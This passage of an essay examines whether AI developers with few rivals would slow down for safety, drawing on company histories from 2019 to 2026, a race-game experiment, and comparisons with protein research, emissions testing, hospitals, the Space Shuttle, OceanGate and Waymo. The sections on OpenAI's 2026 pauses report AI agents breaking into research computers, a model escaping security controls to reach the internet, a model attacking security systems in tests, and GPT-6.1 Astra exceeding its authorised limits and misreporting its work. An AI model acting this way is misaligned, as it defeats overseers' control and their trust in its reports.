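The model also leaves out losses to the public. Its companies are careful because a catastrophe would destroy everything they have at stake. If a sole developer expected to lose only a third of its value, perhaps because a government would rescue it or most of the damage would fall on others, it would give the danger about a third as much weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it would then accept a risk of roughly 12% instead of 6%. The 69-month takeoff period therefore reflects only the companies' interests, and the public might prefer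 a longer or shorter one.

A takeoff period that long also requires compute to keep doubling every six months for almost six years, which would multiply it nearly 3,000 times. A sole developer, with no rivals to outspend, might have far less compute. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continued afterwards, a developer would have less to gain by finishing sooner.

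Finally, the calculation depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, which nobody has measured. If it didn't reduce the hazard at all, waiting would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous models, and neither the three racing companies nor a sole developer would have any reason to slow down.

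## What AI developers have done when they were ahead

Most of the formal models predict that a developer takes more care when its rivals are far behind. Several AI companies have been ahead for a time since 2019, and what they delayed or hurried provides a test of that prediction. The test is rough because their finances and the technology changed along with their leads.

### OpenAI with few rivals

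In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote more convincing text than earlier models. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had trained and published a copy of about the same size, using roughly $50,000 worth of computing power.

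The students' copy appeared in August, so OpenAI's lead was about six months. OpenAI held the full model back for nine months. It lost little by waiting, because it had no products to sell and the decision brought it a great deal of publicity. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

OpenAI had more reason to hurry with its next model, GPT-3. In 2019 it had set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. It described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and opened a paid service to selected customers two weeks later. OpenAI said that sales would fund its research and that running the model on its own computers would let it cut off anyone who misused it. The Israeli company AI21 Labs began selling access to a model of similar size 14 months after OpenAI's service opened.

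OpenAI looked for customers quickly even though it had a lead of more than a year, but it kept a waiting list until November 2021. The need for revenue explains the quick start better than fear of rivals does. Caution or a shortage of chips may explain the waiting list.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

In May 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a model that could hold a conversation. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some Google researchers had wanted to release a chatbot since 2020, but that executives had refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the researchers left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google let the public try LaMDA only in a limited test app.

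OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red", and The New York Times reported that they planned to "recalibrate" the amount of risk they would accept. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023. According to Bloomberg, one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and a senior manager overruled a risk assessment that had found it unready.

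Google held a chatbot back for about two years and then hurried one out in less than four months. This is the strongest early evidence that competition makes developers rush, because the company and its technology changed little in between. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot even if it made mistakes, and Google might have hurried if it had learned this some other way.

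Google's earlier patience may also have been self-interested. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot might replace, so it had a reason to wait (Arrow's replacement effect). Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Google still pressed on with its research, and in April 2022 it announced PaLM, a model about four times the size of LaMDA.

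Google lost ground by waiting. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the company should have had a head start of years because it had developed the underlying technology, but that the race caught it "flat-footed". Other leading developers may have concluded that holding back a finished product is dangerous.

### The first Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began releasing Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei describes the delay as an attempt to avoid starting a race, and it lasted until ChatGPT had started one. Anthropic could wait because it was still small and had raised $580 million in April 2022.

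OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent the seven months in between testing and adjusting the model. It said it did this partly because it worried that the launch would speed up the race. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger, but OpenAI released the model without waiting.

OpenAI took its time with GPT-4, its strongest model, but in the same months it hurried out ChatGPT, which used an older, weaker model. According to The New York Times, it rushed because its executives feared that a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready.

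GPT-4 then put OpenAI ahead for about a year. In April 2023 Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. In July it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Fortune magazine reported in 2024 that the team responsible never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team that May. OpenAI did wait before training a successor, as the models predict, although it was also short of chips. It seems to have devoted less to safety during that time than it had promised.

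### Less time for testing

Other developers caught up in 2024. That May, OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. New models also came out more often by then, so each differed less from the last and may have needed less testing. But Altman gave a clear example of race dynamics in January 2025, when he responded to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model by welcoming the new competitor and writing that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

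Despite the same pressure, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, which it had planned to release in July 2025. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the company as saying that it could not take the weights back once they were out. The model appeared in early August, after a delay of less than four weeks. A developer that can withdraw a faulty product loses less by releasing it early, so even a hurried company has reason to take more care with a release it cannot undo.

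### Two models that were good at hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave it only to a few dozen organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release even though it could not count on a long lead. It may have given up less than it seems, because the model was expensive to run and the company had few chips to spare. Siegler traces the later caution among leading AI developers to the Mythos models.

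OpenAI faced a similar choice in early August, when it found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest danger level in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI was the first frontier developer to promise to slow one of its own models because of such a danger.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but gave only a handful of partners access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). Customers also had to accept safety checks that sometimes interrupted legitimate work. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models the same week (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). So OpenAI restricted its best model when customers had plenty of alternatives.

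### OpenAI's pauses

By then OpenAI had also interrupted training. After discovering on 20 July that AI agents had broken into its research computers, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer. The new security measures had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring increased the monitored models' use of computing power by about 20%.

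The large run restarted on 28 August, less than six weeks after the break-in came to light. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of what its safety work achieved. In a test with impossible or very hard tasks, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Some of that improvement came from research that OpenAI had begun long before the pause.

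OpenAI slowed down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its precautions were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* warned that commercial pressure might soon end the slowdown. The slowdown ended within weeks, but only after OpenAI put new safeguards in place.

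A company whose agents have broken into its own computers has to repair those computers for its own sake, and a sole developer would have done the same. The July pause shows that a developer with close rivals can still take a few weeks for urgent repairs. It is weaker evidence that the developer would accept the same delay to protect other people.

OpenAI slowed down again in September. It delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. At the end of that month it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or report accurately what it had done (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1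 Astra over safety concerns*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

This cancellation is harder to explain as self-protection, because OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold and made its customers wait until November for GPT-6.2. But customers would soon have noticed that GPT-6.1 misreported its own work, and some would have left for Anthropic or Google. Competition may therefore have encouraged OpenAI to withhold the model.

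### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on what its staff did with the chips they could no longer use for Astra. The figures cover the week after 7 August, when the company moved Astra into more secure research environments. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2% for Astra-class models. It rose by 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

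These percentages imply the relative sizes of the two groups. If Astra-class work started at 100 units, it fell by 59.2. Other models gained 85% of that, or about 50 units, which was a 17.2% rise, so they started at about 293.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2% |

Astra's share fell from a quarter to a tenth, but researchers found other work for nearly all the chips, so the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that new controls on one kind of work will shift computing power to other uses, and that discussions about slowing AI should take this into account.

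The shift still slowed frontier development, because the other models were not OpenAI's strongest. But experiments on weaker models can produce ideas that work on stronger ones, so Astra probably lost less progress than the 59% figure implies. A sole developer would have the same reason to keep using its chips. If it had promised to pause its most dangerous model, we should expect it to work harder on everything else.

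### The calls of 12 September

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the morning. An hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed soon after midday, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had been saying that it did not need to slow down.

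None of them said how much they would slow down, or when. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the companies only wanted rules that favoured them.

From the outside, developers did not appear to slow down over the next two months. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 18 days after the calls, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models in November. That autumn, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, companies had probably trained much of what they released in October and November before the calls were made, so a change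 of pace would take time to show up in releases.

Competition law was one of two things that made it hard to turn the agreement into a joint slowdown. Companies that limit their output together can face prosecution for collusion, and people close to the leading developers told the Financial Times that they feared this. Amodei wants a narrow legal exemption for talks about safety, according to 凤凰网's account of the newspaper's reporting, *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). A sole developer would not need an exemption, because it could slow down without anyone's agreement.

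Another reason given for not slowing down is competition with China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we can't pause" because the Chinese would not. By this reasoning, a single American developer could slow down for some months, but would then face the same pressure from China as several American developers would.

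### Anthropic's six weeks

Eleven weeks after his September essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January so that it could first improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Unlike OpenAI in July, Anthropic was not responding to an accident. ABC News reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

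Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so customers had a new model to use during the pause.

The other new measure was the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Because customers never see the decision to start using a model this way, a sole developer would otherwise find it the easiest decision to rush.

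Anthropic's six-week delay was nearly as long as the seven-week median lead at the frontier. The company was roughly level with OpenAI when it announced the delay, so it risked falling behind. That counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But when Amodei called the delay very substantial, he was comparing it with the distance to his rivals. He still rejected stopping entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

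Anthropic may have risked less than this comparison suggests. A reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn, and argued that Chinese companies were falling behind because they could no longer copy American models so easily. If so, Anthropic could slow down with little risk that its competitors would catch up. The $81 billion it had raised from its share sale 11 days earlier also made slowing down easier.

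Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. Other news may have moved them, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but a company whose shareholders tolerate such a delay cannot easily attribute its speed to pressure from them.

### Longer leads and longer delays

The table compares the best-documented delays with the lead that the company had, or with a typical lead at the time.

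| What the company held back | For how long | Lead | What had changed when it went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version of GPT-2, 2019 | 9 months | About 6 months | Others had copied it, and OpenAI had seen little misuse |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Most of a year | Unknown | ChatGPT had come out |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months | About a year | OpenAI had tested and adjusted it |
| OpenAI's largest training run, 2026 | Less than 6 weeks | About 7 weeks | New safeguards were in place |
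| Anthropic's next model, 2026–27 | At least 6 weeks | About 7 weeks | The delay continues |

As leads shrank, delays fell from months to weeks, as we would expect if rivals limit how long a developer will wait. But delays did not shrink as a share of the lead. OpenAI delayed GPT-4 for a little over half as long as the lead it later held, and Anthropic's six-week delay would take up most of a typical lead in 2026.

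Five cases are weak evidence, but they could mean that developers will delay for a good part of whatever lead they have, in which case a sole developer might wait for a long time. Companies announce their delays but not the tests they skip, so a list of known delays makes them look more patient than they are. AI also advanced faster in 2026 than in 2022, so a six-week delay held back more progress in 2026.

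### Strong models kept inside

Most of these delays did not stop the company's own staff from using the model. When OpenAI first announced the restrictions on Astra, it said it was pausing only those internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using agents that would have cost a customer more than $600 a day, up from about $150 in July. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed this increase and guesses that staff received Astra in late July, around the time OpenAI paused some of its training.

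By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 days for every day that a person in OpenAI's research organisation worked. People still directed the work, since more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI had aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September and says it met that goal. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. A deadline that a company sets for itself could keep its staff hurrying even without competitors.

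Public releases also reveal little about how advanced a company's internal models are. Five days after it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI describes as one of mathematics' deepest open questions. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release these models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought that the companies should stop training new ones. Mills spoke to more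 than two dozen people familiar with these debates.

Keeping the strongest models internal would end the rush to release them but not the rush to build them. The public would also lose its main way of seeing which developer was ahead. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

### What sceptics make of the pauses

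Some observers doubt that the companies slowed down for safety. 东方财富网's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, calls such announcements the latest fashion in America for showing off what a model can do. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that the model is very powerful. Critics made the same complaint about GPT-2. A company gives up less for this publicity when the pause is short, but publicity doesn't explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 well, since OpenAI had to admit that the model was dishonest.

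Siegler also suspects that the companies might want regulation that keeps out newcomers, need to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or simply have run out of computing power.

The share-sale explanation does not fit OpenAI's behaviour well. On the day of the September calls, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, though this could also have been a convenient reason to give if the company's finances were not ready. Anthropic announced its delay only after its shares had begun trading, so it did not need the savings to attract buyers.

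A shortage of chips is more plausible as a partial explanation. A company that is short of chips gives up less by being cautious, because it can use them elsewhere, though a shortage would not make it cancel a training run it badly wanted. When OpenAI restricted Astra, other teams took over the chips almost at once. Anthropic, which was short of capacity, could use chips freed from pre-training to serve customers.

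The suspicion about regulation is hard to settle because a sincere company would also ask for rules that bind its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, wrote that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. Such lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is, and it suggests that OpenAI is more willing to slow down on its own terms than on a regulator's.

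The companies reply that they have already made sacrifices to be cautious. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop altogether if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. But some of the companies' employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

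Readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one group of models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of their training, in which case the delay would change little. Another reader answered that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders may not have to rely on a whistleblower, because Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators inside the company. If they have the employee-like access that Amodei proposes, they could check what Anthropic's chips were doing between November and January.

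## Evidence from experiments and from other fields

Experiments let researchers change one thing at a time, which they cannot do when studying the history of AI companies. In some other industries, a second competitor entered on a known date, so researchers can compare what happened before and after.

### People playing a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people played an online race game in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe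 player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

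From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, although the experimenters had predicted it would. Before the race, each player had picked one of six gambles as a measure of their taste for risk. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose the unsafe option.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. Suppose a player is level with the opponent and would choose unsafe half the time after both had played safe. The experiment's estimates imply that the player would choose unsafe about 65% of the time if the opponent had just played unsafe instead.

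The effect of being ahead or behind is less clear than the title suggests. For the same two players, being one step ahead would lower the figure from 50% to about 43%, and being one step behind would raise it to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out how each player began. After a round in which both players chose unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with the leader slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The experimenters looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed.

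Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people behave without one, but its payoffs show what a lone player should do. Suppose this player always collects the prize, earns 1 unit for each safe round and 2 for each unsafe one, and plays nine rounds, the average length of a game under the rules.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices by players with a rival | Lone player who is always safe | Lone player who is always unsafe |
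|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 109 units | 106 units |
| 60% | 56% | 109 units | 47 units |
| 90% | 56% | 109 units | 12 units |

A lone player who wanted the most money would always play safe. A player whose rival always played unsafe would earn 5.4 units by always playing safe, but an average of 6.8 by matching the rival, even at the 90% risk. In theory, then, the rival accounts for all the unsafe choices. But the game's design almost guarantees this result, because a lone player gains so little from speed. Some people playing alone might still choose unsafe out of curiosity or boredom, and the experimenters could easily measure this by adding a group without opponents.

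In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game in races of two to five players. Models with similar rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to risk and to their opponents, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but not keep track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence about what companies or people would do.

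### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database. For most of them, the database records how long the team took to deposit the result after collecting its data. It also includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data, which is an objective measure of quality.

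Because Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, they used facts that scientists knew in advance, such as which organism a protein came from, to predict how often others would cite its structure. Projects ranked near the top by predicted citations were about 60% more likely than those near the bottom to end in a race between teams. Teams also finished the top projects two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 22 months, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

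Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins is worse simply because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as they can. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to fear that someone will publish first. If difficulty explained the whole quality gap, the quality of their work should have fallen just as steeply on promising proteins, but it fell much less. From this difference, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made work on promising proteins four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse. Competition would then explain a little over half of the quality gap. They consider this estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

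The structural-genomics groups still worked faster than everyone else, taking about seven months on average to deposit a structure rather than 20, mainly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. They also tended to work on simpler proteins. A group with little to fear from rivals can work quickly without being careless, so speed alone is a poor measure of rushing.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that comes closer to showing how scientists would work without a rival. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A randomly chosen group was told that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10%, and the rest were told it was above 90%. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second said 11. The second group planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, though the reduction was 5% to 10% for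 the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Scientists in other fields mostly responded in the same direction.

These answers are about hypothetical projects, and only about one in ten of the structural biologists replied. People may also admit more readily that they would hurry than that they would skip checks. But the experiment varies only the competition people expect, which no study of AI companies has done. It suggests that a rival can make people work much faster but only somewhat less carefully.

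### Garages that test exhaust fumes

Many governments require emissions tests for cars and leave the testing to private garages. Drivers want to pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people. A garage that competes for customers therefore has a reason to pass cars that should fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages in New York State, where the state sets the price of a test. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This means that for each extra neighbour, a garage passed a little over 1% of the cars it would otherwise have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when they had neighbours, which suggests that competition for customers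 was the cause.

This effect is very small, and garages in busy areas may differ from others in ways the data does not capture. The study also provides little evidence about monopoly, because drivers whose garage has no other garage within 0.2 miles can easily go a little further to find one.

Chile's government decides how many companies may test vehicles in each area, and about half of the more than 50 markets outside Santiago are monopolies. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 13 markets in which the government let in another company. For cars at least ten years old, they compared the same car's results at existing stations before and after the new company opened.

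The chance of passing the whole inspection, which covers safety and emissions, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, which halved the failure rate. Most of the change came with the second company, and further companies added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the tiny effects in New York, where garages already had many competitors.

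About six months before the new competitor opened, the stations also became more lenient, perhaps to win a reputation for easy passes while they still had the market to themselves. The threat of entry was enough to change a monopolist's behaviour, although in this case the monopolist knew that the competitor was coming.

Fine-particle air pollution rose by about 20% after the newcomers entered, but the estimate is imprecise and the increase faded after two years. Traffic accidents did not increase, even though stations also became more lenient about brakes and steering. This may be because drivers care about their own brakes and repair them even if the car passes inspection.

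The main weakness is that the findings all depend on 13 markets. The effect on pass rates also becomes smaller and less certain unless the analysis allows each station its own long-term trend. And Chile's monopolists had unusually little to gain from leniency. The law fixed the number of cars they received, their contracts capped the price, and they could lose the right to operate if inspectors caught them cheating.

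### Hospitals that cannot cut their prices

Competition can also save lives. In the 2000s, the English National Health Service began to let patients choose their hospital, gave them information about quality and set the price of each treatment centrally. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared 162 hospitals before and after this change. Where hospitals had more competitors, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. The estimates imply that where the market was 10% less concentrated, the death rate after heart attacks fell by about 3%.

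According to NBER's summary of the research, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, hospitals were paid only if they attracted patients. They could not do this by lowering prices, so they had to offer better care.

An earlier reform of the same health service had the opposite result. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care and competed for their contracts. Burgess, Gossage and Propper, in *Competition and Quality*, found that heart-attack patients were more likely to die where there was more competition. The buyers could compare prices and waiting times more easily than death rates, so a hospital that saved money on emergency care was unlikely to lose a contract over it.

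In both studies, the hospitals with many competitors were mostly in cities, where care might have improved or worsened for reasons other than competition. But it is hard to see why city hospitals would have done worse in one decade and better in the next unless the rules of competition mattered.

The evidence from hospitals, like that from garages, supports the earlier point that competition is best at reducing faults that customers notice. If so, removing an AI developer's rivals would have mixed effects on safety, depending on the kind of harm.

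### The Space Shuttle

From 1981 to 2011, NASA's Space Shuttle was the only American spacecraft for carrying people. Fourteen astronauts died in two Shuttle accidents, and investigators found that schedule pressure contributed to both.

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, reported that NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, without enough spare parts or training time to reach that rate.

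NASA won support for the Shuttle in the 1970s by promising cheap and frequent flights, and the government then made it the main launcher for satellites as well as astronauts. The commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident concluded that depending on one launcher had put "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate". By this account, having no alternative made NASA rush more, because any delay held up everyone who relied on the Shuttle. But the Shuttle also had some competition from Europe's Ariane rocket, which was launching commercial satellites, so rivalry may explain part of the rush.

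Rivalry cannot explain much of the second accident. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later. By then NASA had long since stopped launching commercial satellites, and Russia had become a partner in building the International Space Station.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had been trying to finish the core of the space station by 19 February 2004. The agency had accepted this deadline after large cost overruns damaged its standing with the White House and Congress, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Shuttle's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. After foam hit a booster on a flight in October 2002, managers kept flying instead of stopping to fix the problem. The board thought that when foam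 later struck Columbia, managers worried less about the danger to the shuttle than about the effect on the schedule.

After each shuttle accident, NASA stopped flying shuttles for about two and a half years, far longer than any AI company has paused so far. An organisation with no close rival can evidently tolerate a very long delay once it accepts that a danger exists. NASA did not accept this before the accidents, when it had a budget to defend and promises to keep.

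### OceanGate's Titan

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Nobody else was offering regular trips there at the time. On 18 June 2023 Titan's carbon-fibre hull collapsed during a dive, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's founder and chief executive.

The US Coast Guard concluded in August 2025 that the deaths aboard the Titan submersible were preventable. OceanGate never had Titan certified by an independent body, and in 2018 it fired its director of marine operations after he raised concerns about the hull. Passengers heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, and the company's sensors then showed that the hull was behaving differently. OceanGate did not investigate properly and kept diving.

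One reason was a lack of money. The company had so little that it left Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, which may have weakened the hull further, and asked some employees to work without pay for a time. Another reason was Rush's ambition to show that a new kind of hull could open the deep sea to more people. He saw the usual certification as an obstacle to innovation. The Coast Guard also described a workplace in which employees feared being fired if they raised safety concerns.

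OceanGate put off its first Titanic trips for several years and replaced an earlier hull after finding a crack. But by 2023, another delay would have left the struggling company without income, so it had a reason to hurry even without a rival. It was much like the indebted company in the earlier example, which risks an accident to avoid bankruptcy.

### Waymo after Cruise closed

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is an example of a more careful company. In 2023, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were both running driverless taxis in San Francisco. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, partly because officials believed the company had not been open about what happened. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and General Motors ended the taxi business in December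 2024.

For well over a year, Waymo had almost no competition in American driverless taxis. If rivals had been the main reason for its speed, it should have slowed down. The table shows how many paid rides it gave.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week | Competition in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 10,000 | Cruise was expanding |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | Cruise had withdrawn its driverless cars |
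| April 2025 | 250,000 | Cruise had closed |
| December 2025 | About 450,000 | Tesla and Zoox had begun small services |

Waymo's rides grew fivefold in the first year shown, when Cruise was present for only five months, and fivefold again in the next 11 months. Waymo therefore kept growing at about the same rate without a rival. It had other reasons to grow, since Alphabet had invested billions of dollars, demand was strong, and Tesla had been promising a competing service for years.

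However, a company can grow fast without rushing. Waymo's researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo began testing driverless motorway trips with employees in January 2024 but did not offer them to the public until November 2025. It still had to correct its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

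Waymo was already cautious when Cruise left. The two companies faced the same competition in 2023, but Cruise took greater risks. Differences in management and money seem to have mattered at least as much as rivalry. Cruise's end also gave Waymo a reason to be careful that did not depend on competitors, because it showed that one badly handled accident could finish a company.

### Why accident reports overstate haste

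Governments investigate disasters, such as the implosion of a submersible, in detail, but they rarely investigate projects that avoided disaster. The cases we know most about are therefore mostly ones in which something went wrong.

Accident reports can make rushing seem more common than it is among organisations without close rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 such organisations. Ten rush and each has a 20% chance of a serious accident, while the other 90 are careful and each has a 1% chance. On average, those that rush will cause two accidents and the careful ones 0.9. Someone who read only the accident reports would find rushing in about 70% of them, and might conclude that most of these organisations rush, when only a tenth do.

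Investigators also judge decisions knowing that an accident happened. Almost every large project has deadlines and worried engineers, but these look much worse in hindsight. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times under some degree of schedule pressure, and the crew returned safely on 133 of those flights.

Including Waymo as a contrast does not solve this problem, because Waymo is also famous, in its case for success. Challenger, Columbia, Titan and the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat show that organisations can rush without a close rival, and Waymo shows that a company without one can be fairly careful, but these cases do not show how common either outcome is. The Chilean stations are better evidence of that, because Barahona and colleagues included every market in which a competitor arrived, whether or not anything went wrong.

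### What carries over to AI

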